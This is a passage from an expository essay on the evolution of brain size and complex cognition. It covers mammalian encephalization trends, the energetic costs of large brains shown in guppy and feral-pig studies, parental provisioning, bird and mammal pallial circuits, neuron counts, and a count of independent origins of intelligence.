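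On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate. That multiplier is about 21 on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African species, and 16 over 40 million years on the branch leading to living elephants. The multiplier measures the speed of both increases and decreases, and a single bad measurement could inflate it on a branch with one species at its tip. The human branch stands out because its burst of growth added to an increase that primates had already sustained for tens of millions of years.

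Orders without a trend can still include large-brained species, such as elephants and dolphins. The test detects growth that recurs across an order, so it would miss one or two bursts in the ancestors of a few species.

### Comparisons that include fossils

Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, used a simpler test on 511 species, about two fifths of them extinct. They tested whether, within each group, genera that appeared later had larger brains for their body size. As in the later study, there was a strong trend across all mammals, but it did not hold in every group.

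| Group | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | rise, fastest of any order | rise, strongest of any order |
| Carnivores | rise in the dog branch, none in the cat branch | rise |
| Rodents | not included | rise |
| Whales and dolphins | rise | no trend |
| Horses, rhinos and tapirs | rise, mainly in horses | too few species to test |
| Other hoofed mammals | none overall, but a rise in camels and their relatives | no trend |
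| Shrews, moles and hedgehogs | no trend | no trend |
| Bats | not included | no trend |

The main disagreement is over whales, and it may come from differences in method. Shultz and Dunbar's test counts any tendency for later genera to have larger brains, even if it comes from a single jump in brain size when dolphins first evolved.

Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, studied how such changes came about in 1,311 living and 107 extinct species. Their model allowed the line relating brain size to body size to shift on any branch of the tree, and they found 30 separate lines. For each shift, they compared average brain and body sizes before and after. The shift came mainly from a change in brain size in humans, elephants and dolphins, and mainly from a change in body size in great apes, seals, and the group that contains baboons and macaques.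 When the ancestors of seals took to the water, for example, their body size came to vary widely, while their brain size varied much less. Large seals therefore have small brains for their body size, although selection may never have favoured small brains.

Their comparison of a polar bear with a California sea lion shows why this matters for intelligence. The two animals weigh about the same, and the bear's brain is twice as large. But relative to the regions that run basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions linked to higher cognition. Sea lions can also learn new sounds.

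Many of the 30 lines may be pieces of the single curve. Smaers and colleagues found steep lines in bats and shrews and very flat ones in great apes and seals, roughly as the curve predicts for small and large animals. The curve would not predict the hominins' line, which is the steepest of all. Venditti and colleagues tested their curve against one line per order, not against all 30, so the question is still open.

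Researchers also disagree about whether brains take time to catch up when bodies change size. Venditti and colleagues think the apparent delay is a side effect of the curved relationship between brain and body size. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compared pairs of living primates and reports that body size does change first. With updated dates, the time since two species split explained about 20 percent of the variation in relative brain size between them. Dunbar got a much tighter fit by sorting the pairs into five clusters according to their distance from a sloping line, but this sorting makes the points in each cluster follow the line's slope, so the tighter fit adds little evidence. The analysis also used straight lines throughout rather than a curve.

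Despite these disputes, all three large comparisons found no single pattern across mammals, and found the most extreme brain growth in hominins or in primates generally. All three also reject treating every departure from one straight line as selection on the brain. It is therefore fair to say that large brains were repeatedly selected for in primates. The same is probably true of carnivores, though the evidence is better for dogs and their relatives than for cats and theirs. For rodents, the claim rests on one analysis and a weaker trend, and it does not hold for mammals in general.

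### Was sociality the cause?

Shultz and Dunbar also found that brains had grown fastest in orders and suborders where many living species form stable social groups. The correlation was 0.92 across six orders and 0.77 across nine suborders. Both correlations are high but come from very few data points, and the analysis uses the social habits of living species in place of those of ancestors going back tens of millions of years.

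Later work within single orders gives the social explanation less support. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022), in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, tested 13 possible influences in 124 land carnivores. Species with large home ranges had larger brains for their size, and widely distributed species had smaller ones. Together these two variables explained 12 percent of the variation, and neither group size nor social complexity was in the best model for the whole order. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports that solitary species of African mole-rat tend to have a relatively larger cortex than social ones. Even *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, which defends the social explanation, holds that brain size rises steadily with group size only in monkeys and apes. In other groups, it says, brain size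 differs by mating system instead, with pair-bonded species having larger brains than polygamous ones.

Sociality may thus help explain why brains grew in monkeys and apes, but it is unlikely to be a general cause. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* points instead to the energy parents can give their young.

### Standstills and losses

Bats are the clearest example of brain size evolution slowing down. Relative brain size changed quickly on the branch leading to the first bats, and since then it has evolved about 2.5 times more slowly than the mammalian background, perhaps because extra weight makes flight harder. The cat branch of the carnivores is another example. Michaud and colleagues found a slowdown in hyenas, mongooses and the carnivores of Madagascar, but it appeared in only 23 percent of the alternative family trees they tried. They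 also found that change sped up in dogs and in part of the weasel family.

Brains have also shrunk, even in primates. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) studied 37 living and 23 extinct species. Brains generally grew over time, but both absolute and relative brain size fell along several branches. In Venditti and colleagues' larger tree, brains did not grow on somewhat under a fifth of primate branches. The fall in the bowhead whale's EQ is probably a real loss too, not just an effect of its enormous body. The curve allows for body size, and the branch leading to bowheads still changed nine times as fast as the background rate. A bowhead's brain weighs about 3 kg, far below the 7 kg the curve predicts for a sperm whale.

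The best-known reductions in brain size happened on islands. *Myotragus*, a small goat-like animal that lived on the Balearic Islands, had an EQ of 0.44 on a scale designed for hoofed mammals. For *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (2025), Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues scanned the skull of *Hoplitomeryx*, a much older five-horned ruminant that lived on an island in what is now southern Italy. They found an EQ of 0.68, within the range of living cattle, sheep and antelopes. They suggest that predators explain the difference, because *Hoplitomeryx* lived alongside giant eagles, giant owls and crocodiles while *Myotragus* had few predators, but no one has tested this properly.

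Estimates of how much brains shrank on islands also depend on the ancestor chosen for comparison. The brain of *Myotragus* was about 17 percent smaller than those of its mainland relatives several million years earlier, and the animal may have inherited much of that difference. Dwarf hippos on Madagascar also had reduced brains, while some other island dwarfs had larger brains for their size than their closest mainland relatives.

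The most striking reduction in brain size may have occurred in our own genus. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of about 430 cm³. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* argues from its teeth and skull that it descended from *Homo erectus* on Java, whose brain was about twice as large. Some researchers think it descended from an earlier, smaller-brained African hominin, in which case its brain would have shrunk much less. Despite its small brain, it made sophisticated tools, according to Mahon (2024) in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

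No one has calculated the rate at which lineages lose large brains. Judging from the primate figures, losses are common, but gains outnumber them roughly four to one. Most known losses are partial, and none of these comparisons found a whole group of apes or dolphins that had fallen back to the mammalian average. Losses seem most likely where bodies change size greatly or where danger disappears, as in domestication, which also shrinks brains.

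### What a tree of survivors leaves out

Extinction can greatly distort the trend inferred from a tree of living species. If 50 lineages evolve larger brains and 50 evolve smaller ones, but 10 of the first group and 40 of the second die out, then 40 of the 50 survivors have larger brains. That is 80 percent, about the same as the figure for primate branches.

This is unlikely to explain the whole primate trend. Montgomery and colleagues found brain growth when they included extinct species, and hominin skulls show growth within species. In carnivores, Michaud and colleagues found no link between relative brain size and the diversification rate, which is the rate at which a group forms new species minus the rate at which it loses them. Shultz and Dunbar got similar trends for most orders when they left out the fossils, but their data included only 20 fossil primates and four fossil insectivores.

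Comparing living species can also give the wrong starting point. Smaers and colleagues reconstructed an early mammal whose brain was about as large for its body as a living squirrel's or hyrax's, which would mean that bats, shrews and marsupials all lost relative brain size when they split off. But Jerison's graph and the Paleocene skulls both suggest that early placentals had much smaller brains. If so, bats and shrews may have small brains because theirs grew less than those of other mammals, not because they shrank.

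Such trees leave out some groups altogether, including the multituberculates, rodent-like mammals that lasted more than 100 million years but have no living descendants. One of them, *Litovoi*, lived on an island in what is now Romania at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Its skull is the only evidence that it had an unusually small brain.

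## What a larger brain costs and what it buys

Brains grew in some groups, changed slowly in others and shrank on some islands, so a larger brain cannot always be worth having. The main drawback is the energy it uses. In adult humans, the brain makes up about 2 percent of body mass but uses 20 percent of daily energy intake, according to *From fossils to mind*, a 2023 review. Gram for gram, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body.

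Most mammals spend 3 to 4 percent of their resting energy (what the body uses when it is doing nothing) on the brain, and monkeys and apes spend about 8 percent. Human adults spend 20 to 25 percent, five-year-olds 44 percent and newborns 87 percent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013). *From fossils to mind* gives a higher figure for childhood, more than 60 percent at the age when the brain forms connections fastest.

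The energy a larger brain needs also depends on which part grows. In humans, the cerebellum holds roughly 80 percent of the neurons but uses only about 10 percent of the brain's energy, while the cerebral cortex holds about 20 percent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 percent. The cortex uses about 24 times as much energy per neuron, so two brains with the same number of neurons can differ greatly in energy use.

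Animals cannot reduce their brains' energy use when food runs short, and a shortage during growth usually does lasting damage. The expensive brain hypothesis holds that a lineage can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or spends less on something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction. The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that a larger brain helps an animal respond to new dangers and shortages, so it lives longer. Both can be true, and whether a lineage evolves a larger brain depends on whether the survival benefit outweighs the energy demand.

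### Guppies bred for brain size

Comparing species cannot easily show whether a larger brain causes any of these effects, so Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden bred guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad, for brain size. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents. They worked out how far each parent's brain was above or below the size expected for its body length, and added the two figures for each pair. In each population, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the highest totals founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the 15 with the lowest totals founded a small-brained one. This gave three lines of each kind, and the researchers repeated the selection each generation.

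The lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size after two generations. By the fifth, they differed by 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. The random-walk model discussed earlier needed a change of only about 8 percent in a million years to match Russell's curve. A shortage of heritable variation therefore probably isn't what keeps most brains small.

Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and 19 percent fewer offspring, and they grew more slowly when young. But large-brained females did better on a test of telling different numbers of objects apart. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014)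 reported that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020), brain size did not predict the learning strategies of 96 females on a task in which the rewarded option kept switching.

Better learning matters to evolution only if it helps animals survive or breed. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues tested whether larger brains help guppies survive predators in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015). They put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams, half from large-brained lines and half from small-brained ones. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were alive, against 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones. Among males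 the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 percent, too close to count as a difference. The researchers suspect that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are more colourful and so easier to see.

One possible reason for the females' advantage is that they take fewer risks. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015).

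Larger brains also seem to shorten guppies' lives when there are no predators. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 guppies, each alone in a tank with plenty of food, until they died. Large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and small-brained fish 1,274, or 22 percent longer, probably because a larger brain leaves less energy for maintaining the body. In birds, however, Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, compared 384 species and found that those with larger brains for their size had longer maximum lifespans, although the link was fairly weak. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that larger brains lengthen life where cleverness prevents many deaths and shorten it where most animals die of old age.

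It is unclear whether guppies gain more from a larger brain than they lose. To make up for having 19 percent fewer offspring, a large-brained female would need about 23 percent more breeding time (1 ÷ 0.81). In the stream experiment, large-brained females were only about 15 percent more likely to survive to the end. These figures come from different experiments and measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a larger brain would be a net benefit only where predation is heavier or cleverness helps in other ways too. The researchers also fed the fish daily, so the experiment could not show how much a larger brain harms a fish when food is scarce. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies*, still called the evidence linking predation to brain evolution inconclusive.

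Larger brains may have different drawbacks in other animals. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the idea that brains grow at the expense of guts, was "a bit concerned" about extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025) later reported that mice bred for a high resting metabolic rate gained cognitive ability without larger brains, and that their neurons seemed to use more energy. A lineage may therefore be able to use more energy for thinking without leaving evidence of it in fossil skulls.

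### Pigs that went wild

Domestication is a similar but unplanned experiment, in which people protected and fed animals for thousands of years. Most domestic mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, possibly because they no longer need to find food or avoid predators, or because breeders favoured animals that put their energy into meat, milk or young.

Feral animals can show whether living in the wild restores the brain size lost through domestication. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) measured the brain cavities of 92 adult wild boars and pigs, including 18 feral pigs from northern Australia. Settlers began bringing the ancestors of Australia's feral pigs in the late eighteenth century. The feral pigs' brains were still 14 percent smaller than those of wild boars, although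 the researchers had expected about 200 years in the wild to have enlarged them.

The researchers attribute the feral pigs' small brains to scarce food, since starvation and drought kill many feral pigs in Australia and a small brain uses less energy. They also think the pigs' brains shrank further after the animals escaped, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference between feral and domestic pigs was not statistically significant, and mainland European domestic pigs had an even larger shortfall relative to wild boars, 18 percent. That shortfall was also not significant in pairwise comparisons, and it is well below the 30 to 40 percent that older studies reported.

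Captivity alone does not seem to shrink a pig's brain within its lifetime. The team also raised 22 wild-born piglets in pens, and as adults they had brains at least as large as those of hunted wild boars. The difference between wild boars and domestic pigs is therefore probably inherited.

Some other feral animals, including mink, dingoes and the pigs of Sardinia, have larger brains than their domestic ancestry would suggest. Feral pigs on the Galápagos Islands do not, and neither do Mediterranean sheep that have lived wild for thousands of years. Guppy brain size changed by 9 percent in two generations under strong selection, so 200 years should have been long enough for the Galápagos pigs if selection had strongly favoured larger brains and the pigs still carried the necessary genes. Clever behaviour may well have been useful to them, but not useful enough to make up for the energy a larger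 brain uses when food was scarce.

### Slow lives and the survival of young primates

The main drawback of a larger brain in primates is slower reproduction. An earlier comparison of primate species measured the effects in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a species and the average. For each standard deviation of extra relative brain size, females first breed 0.6 standard deviations later and have 0.5 standard deviations fewer young per year, while maximum lifespan rises by only 0.2 standard deviations.

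A hypothetical ape shows why slower reproduction is dangerous. Suppose females first give birth at 15, then every six years until they are 45. Each has six births and, on average, three daughters, so the population holds steady if one daughter in three survives to breed. If a larger brain delays the first birth to 18 and lengthens the gap to eight years, each female has four births and, on average, two daughters, and half of the daughters must survive to breed for the population to hold steady.

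Real apes and other large-brained primates are near this limit. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, warn that the largest-brained primates already have a maximum growth rate (how fast a population could grow under ideal conditions) close to zero. Such species can barely recover from losses unless they keep deaths very low. The extinction record can help show whether large-brained species die out more often.

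Song and van Schaik tested whether larger brains go with better survival of the young. They used long-term records of 18 primate species living in largely undisturbed habitats, with natural predators and no feeding by people, to compare the share of females that survived to breeding age. Species with larger brains for their size had higher survival, even though their young took longer to mature. An extra standard deviation of relative brain size was associated with 0.77 standard deviations more survival, compared with 0.47 for body mass. The benefit was already visible in the first year, before the young could have learned much, so it probably came from their mothers and other adults protecting and feeding them.

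Song and van Schaik consider another explanation, based on a 2024 model by Matthew Zipple and colleagues. In species whose young die if they lose their mother, selection favours mothers that stay alive, even if they breed more slowly. This alone would produce long lives and high survival of young, and large brains might simply occur in the same species. As a first test, Song and van Schaik added maximum adult lifespan to their analysis. Relative brain size still predicted survival and lifespan did not. But many of the lifespans came from zoos and are a poor measure of how often wild mothers die. The test is also inconclusive because it covers 18 species whose brain size, body size and speed of life are closely linked.

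Even if the effect is real, no one has calculated whether it fully makes up for the delay in breeding. Larger brains are also not linked to longer adult lives in all mammals. Whales and dolphins show no such link, and among carnivores in which other adults help the mother, species with larger brains have shorter adult lives. No one has done the same analysis of young animals outside the primates.

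### Parents who pay for the brain

A growing brain uses energy long before it helps the animal find food. In young mammals the brain is also larger relative to the body than in adults, and forming its connections takes extra energy. A young animal that had to feed itself would run short of energy for years before its brain helped it gather more than the brain used. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) call this the bootstrapping problem in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. Under their parental-provisioning hypothesis, large brains could evolve only where parents supplied the energy, through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food brought to the nest.

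The way brains grow fits this. The brains of mammals, and of birds that hatch helpless, grow almost in proportion to their bodies while their parents feed them. After that, a doubling of body mass adds only about 15 percent to the brain. In most fish, amphibians and reptiles, which get little or no food from their parents, a doubling of body mass after hatching adds about 40 percent. These animals build much of their brains with food they find themselves, and their brains end up much smaller.

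Birds allow a closer comparison, because some chicks feed themselves from the day they hatch and others depend on their parents for weeks. *Parental provisioning drives brain size in birds* (Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,176 species. Species had larger brains for their body size if their chicks hatched helpless, their eggs were relatively large, or the parents fed their young for longer.

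A later comparison, *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, covered all the main groups of vertebrates. It used 2,580 species to test whether animals with larger newborns had larger brains, and 1,059 to test the effect of body temperature. Newborn size and brain size were strongly linked among birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), but unrelated among cold-blooded animals that abandon their eggs. Sharks and rays are mostly cold-blooded, yet their brains are about as large for their bodies as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves. Nearly half of the species in the sample nourish their embryos beyond what the egg contains.

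Coelacanths and hagfishes have very large young but small brains, probably because their bodies are cold. As temperature drops, a brain's energy use falls less than the rest of the body's, so a cold animal's brain uses a larger share of its energy and also works less well. Across vertebrates, the effects of warmth and newborn size on brain size reinforced each other. In birds and mammals, body temperature predicted brain size and resting metabolic rate had no direct effect, which agrees with the mouse experiment.

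The fish analysis uses water temperature in place of body temperature and omits feeding after birth because there was too little information on it. The comparisons also cannot show whether larger brains or feeding the young came first, since parents with larger brains may be better at feeding their young. Each probably made the other easier.

If the hypothesis is right, large brains are rare because most vertebrates lack a warm body, heavy investment in each offspring, or both, and so cannot meet a large brain's energy needs. Neither trait seems to have evolved because it supported larger brains. Warm-bloodedness may have helped birds to fly for long periods and mammals to stay active at night. The two groups evolved it separately, so the combination has arisen more than once. Parental feeding cannot be a requirement for every animal, since octopuses have large brains without it. It also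 does not explain why some lineages that feed their young, such as crows, evolved much larger brains than others.

### Social and ecological demands

Some animals that could support a larger brain would have little use for one. Researchers have long argued over whether larger brains are mainly useful for social tasks, such as keeping track of allies and rivals, or ecological ones, such as finding and extracting food. Neither kind of demand explains the gap in relative brain size between vertebrate groups. Birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives still have much larger brains for their size than fishes with more complicated diets and social lives.

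In birds, the usual measures of social and ecological demand, such as group size and the length of social bonds, added little to Griesser and colleagues' model once it accounted for parental feeding. The exceptions were habits that directly affect energy supply, such as long-distance migration. In mammals, the family-tree comparisons showed that group size predicts brain size mostly in monkeys and apes, and that home range is a better predictor in carnivores. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021), which compares models for primates and carnivores, still describes the selection pressures as very uncertain.

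On present evidence, ecological explanations apply to more groups than social ones do. But the bird result does not show that either kind of demand is unimportant. Biologists can measure quite precisely how long parents feed their chicks, whereas group size is a crude measure of how hard social life is, and the more precise measure tends to show the stronger effect in a statistical model. Raising chicks also takes ecological skill, because the parents must find extra food, choose a safe nest site and keep predators away, and in most birds two parents have to coordinate their work.

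## Independent origins of complex cognition

Crows and chimpanzees both solve unfamiliar problems and learn from others of their kind. Their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal, lived about 320 million years ago. Birds and mammals may have inherited some of the brain circuits behind these behaviours from this ancestor, or they may have evolved them separately. Nothing is left of the ancestor's brain, so biologists compare the brains of living animals to find out. Parts that both groups inherited should have similar cells and develop similarly in embryos. Parts that evolved separately may do the same job but be built differently.

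### How birds and mammals build similar circuits

Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, whose neurons lie in six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons instead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, anatomists in the first half of the twentieth century took this to mean that bird behaviour was mostly reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the connections inside the clusters of pigeons and other birds and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the main bird cluster, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), grow from different parts of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain.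 He concluded that the circuits had evolved separately.

The disputed circuit has three types of neurons. Input neurons receive sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. Integrator neurons combine these signals, and output neurons send the result to other parts of the brain. In February 2025, the journal *Science* published three studies that compared bird and mammal brains cell by cell.

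In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked how the circuit forms in chicks, mice and geckos (amniotes are reptiles, birds and mammals). They injected embryos with a chemical that cells take into their DNA when they divide. Neurons that form soon after the injection keep this label, so their positions in older embryos show which station of the circuit they went to.

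| Circuit | Part of the pallium it grows from | Order in which the neurons form |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | dorsal | output first, integrators last |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | dorsal | output first |
| Chick hyperpallium (a second bird cluster) | dorsal | no link between a neuron's age and its station |
| Chick DVR | ventral | input first |
| Gecko DVR | ventral | input first |

The gecko results come from only eight embryos, too few for statistical analysis. The chick results are firmer, and neither chick circuit forms in the same order as in the mouse.

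The cells differ too. The team measured which genes were active in about 3,000 early-forming neurons from each species and had a computer sort the pooled cells by similarity. Chick and mouse inhibitory neurons, which damp signals, ended up in the same four groups. But four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the three stations, consisted almost entirely of cells from a single species.

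Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, reached a similar result with a much larger sample. They catalogued 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and compared them with mouse and lizard cells using three matching methods. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had a clear counterpart in the mouse, as did excitatory neurons in parts of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Excitatory neurons elsewhere had diverged, although those in one part of the bird DVR still resembled neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex.

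The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, looked at the DNA switches that give each type of cell its identity. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues trained a deep-learning system to recognize combinations of these switches and found very similar combinations across species in inhibitory neurons and in cells other than neurons.

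In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a coauthor of the developmental study, compares the sensory circuits of birds and mammals to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats inherited a forelimb from their common ancestor and separately turned it into a wing. Birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium with inhibitory neurons and a hippocampus, then probably evolved their main sensory circuits separately.

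The argument for separate evolution is only probable because it assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge, that inherited parts develop in the same way in all descendants. This holds for the cerebellum, whose neurons form in the same order in several amniotes. But Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons from a dorsal and a ventral region of the chicken pallium become more alike as they mature. If one animal can make similar neurons from different starting points, a different starting point in another species is weaker evidence of separate evolution. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains that biologists still disagree about how many regions the embryonic pallium has and which ones correspond between species. The gecko's dorsal cortex, like the mouse's, forms output neurons first, so the common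 ancestor may have had a simple dorsal circuit that mammals elaborated and birds rebuilt.

Quanta Magazine asked three specialists whether Puelles or Karten had been right, and their answers differed. Maria Tosches of Columbia University chose Puelles, Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the developmental study, said both had been right.

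This dispute matters less than it seems to for counting how many times complex cognition evolved. Chickens, mice and geckos all use the circuits in question to process sensory information, and none of them is especially clever. Complex cognition evolved much later, in only a few bird and mammal lineages, such as crows and apes. Even if Karten was entirely right about the circuit, crows and apes would still count as separate origins. The studies help to settle how much of the underlying circuitry crows and apes inherited from a common ancestor.

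### Neuron counts

Birds and mammals with brains of the same size can have very different numbers of neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in small samples. The brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, contained on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also had a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than primates did. A blue-and-yellow macaw had about 1.9 billion neurons there and a rhesus macaque about 1.7 billion, although the macaque's pallium weighs nearly five times as much. A raven had about 1.2 billion and a capuchin monkey 1.1 billion.

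This explains much of how a bird with a 15 g brain can compete with monkeys. It doesn't fully explain why ravens matched chimpanzees on the cylinder task, because a chimpanzee has several times as many neurons in its pallium as a raven.

Kristina Kverková and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, added reptiles to the comparison. Reptiles have less than a twentieth as many neurons as birds or mammals of similar body size, because their brains are small and their neurons are sparse. Across more than 300 million years, the team found only four major changes in the number of neurons in a brain of a given size. Two came independently with the origins of birds and mammals. The other two were in the core land birds, a large group that includes parrots and crows but also hawks and owls, and in the anthropoids, the monkeys and apes.

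Parrots and crows therefore inherited densely packed brains from a common ancestor, and monkeys and apes inherited theirs from another. Whales and elephants inherited neither of the two later increases and had to rely on brain size. The counts also show that species with larger brains for their body size tend to have denser neurons among reptiles, birds and primates, but not among other mammals. Skulls are therefore a poor guide to neuron density in those other mammals, and two mammal brains of the same mass can be very different. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 g, as Mahon points out, but their behaviour is clearly distinct.

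### Eight lineages

Mussini counts at least eight lineages in which social life, tool use and flexible problem solving came together, all within roughly the past 100 million years. Only one of them, the apes, produced a technological species.

| Lineage | Examples of behaviour | Probable date (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | octopuses solve puzzles and carry objects to use as shelters | partly before 66, partly since |
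| Parrots | Goffin's cockatoos make several tools and use them in sequence | 30–40 |
| Crows | New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, with local designs | under 15 |
| Elephants | strong memory and number skills; branches used as fly swats | 30–8 |
| Whales and dolphins | complex societies with local traditions, some involving tools | from about 35, mainly 15–20 |
| Apes | local tool traditions | under 18 |
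| Old World monkeys | some macaques use stone tools | under 18 |
| New World monkeys | capuchins carry stones and crack food with them | under 27 |

The dates vary in quality. Those for whales and elephants come from series of fossil skulls, while the date for parrots is inferred from the family tree. Keas, which belong to the oldest surviving branch of parrots, can use sticks to set off baited traps, and Goffin's cockatoos, on a different branch, make tools. Mussini therefore traces the necessary abilities to the ancestor of all living parrots. But keas and cockatoos could also have evolved them separately, in which case parrots would count as two origins, both more recent.

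The behavioural evidence also varies. Researchers have tested crows and apes on many kinds of problem for decades. Wild elephants make few tools other than fly swats, and the evidence for sudden insight in captive elephants is tentative. The case for including squid rests mostly on evidence from their relatives. The list would be shorter if it included only species that make tools in the wild, rather than just use them.

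All eight cases fall within the last 100 million years. If an origin were equally likely at any point in the past 540 million years, the chance of this would be (100/540)⁸, or about one in 700,000. Even with only four origins, the chance would be about one in 850. So either the rate has gone up, as it would in a random-walk model with a growing number of lineages, or the record is missing older cases.

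The list probably misses some cases, because biologists can observe behaviour only in living animals. An extinct lineage as clever as crows would be on it only if its skulls showed signs of intelligence. The best-known candidates seem unlikely to qualify. Troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs, had the largest brains for their size of any dinosaurs apart from birds, but their EQs were similar to those of ostriches and chickens. Pterosaurs, the flying reptiles, had lower EQs than all living birds, and the dolphin-shaped ichthyosaurs had brains of reptilian size and structure. However, EQ can fail to identify intelligence in small animals with densely packed neurons, and such animals fossilize badly.

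### Two origins or eleven

Mussini's total would be lower if lineages were grouped more broadly and higher if they were split more finely. Baboons and macaques, for example, seem to have evolved high intelligence separately from each other and from apes, spider monkeys separately from capuchins, and octopuses partly separately from squid and cuttlefish.

To allow for the observer selection effect, the last column below leaves out whichever group contains humans.

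| How the lineages are grouped | Origins | Origins without the human group |
|---|---|---|
| Split as finely as the evidence allows | 11 | 10 |
| Mussini's eight | 8 | 7 |
| All monkeys and apes as one | 6 | 5 |
| All mammals as one | 4 | 3 |
| All mammals as one, all birds as one | 3 | 2 |
| All vertebrates as one | 2 | 1 |

Fossils support counting the three primate groups separately, at least for brain size. Relative brain size increased independently in New World and Old World anthropoids, from about the level of tarsiers (small solitary primates that don't use tools) to at least three times that level in some living species. Within the Old World group, the heavily folded neocortex seems to have evolved separately in monkeys and apes during the past 17 to 18 million years. But all three groups inherited densely packed neurons from their common anthropoid ancestor, so they are less independent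 of one another than elephants are of crows. I would count them as more than one case but fewer than three.

Treating all mammals as one case is harder to defend. The common ancestor of elephants, whales and primates had an EQ of about 0.2 and very probably had no complex cognition to pass on, but its descendants did inherit its neocortex. Mahon found that the main types of excitatory neuron in the neocortex, their electrical properties and the circuits they form are remarkably consistent across mammals, especially among marsupials and placentals. How to count mammals depends on the question. Counting each lineage separately is appropriate for estimating how often complex cognition evolves once animals have a neocortex, while counting mammals once is appropriate for estimating how often evolution produces a suitable brain in the first place.

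The first of these questions is the relevant one for estimating how often complex cognition originates on Earth, and six to eight origins seems a fair count. The best evidence on the second comes from animals that didn't inherit a vertebrate brain.

### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

The last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates lived between 500 and 600 million years ago. It plausibly had no brain, although this is inferred from living animals because no fossil preserves its nervous system. Yet cuttlefish can refuse a piece of food now to get a better one later, and octopuses can find their way from memory. One species of octopus assembles a shelter and carries it around for later use, which may be a sign of planning.

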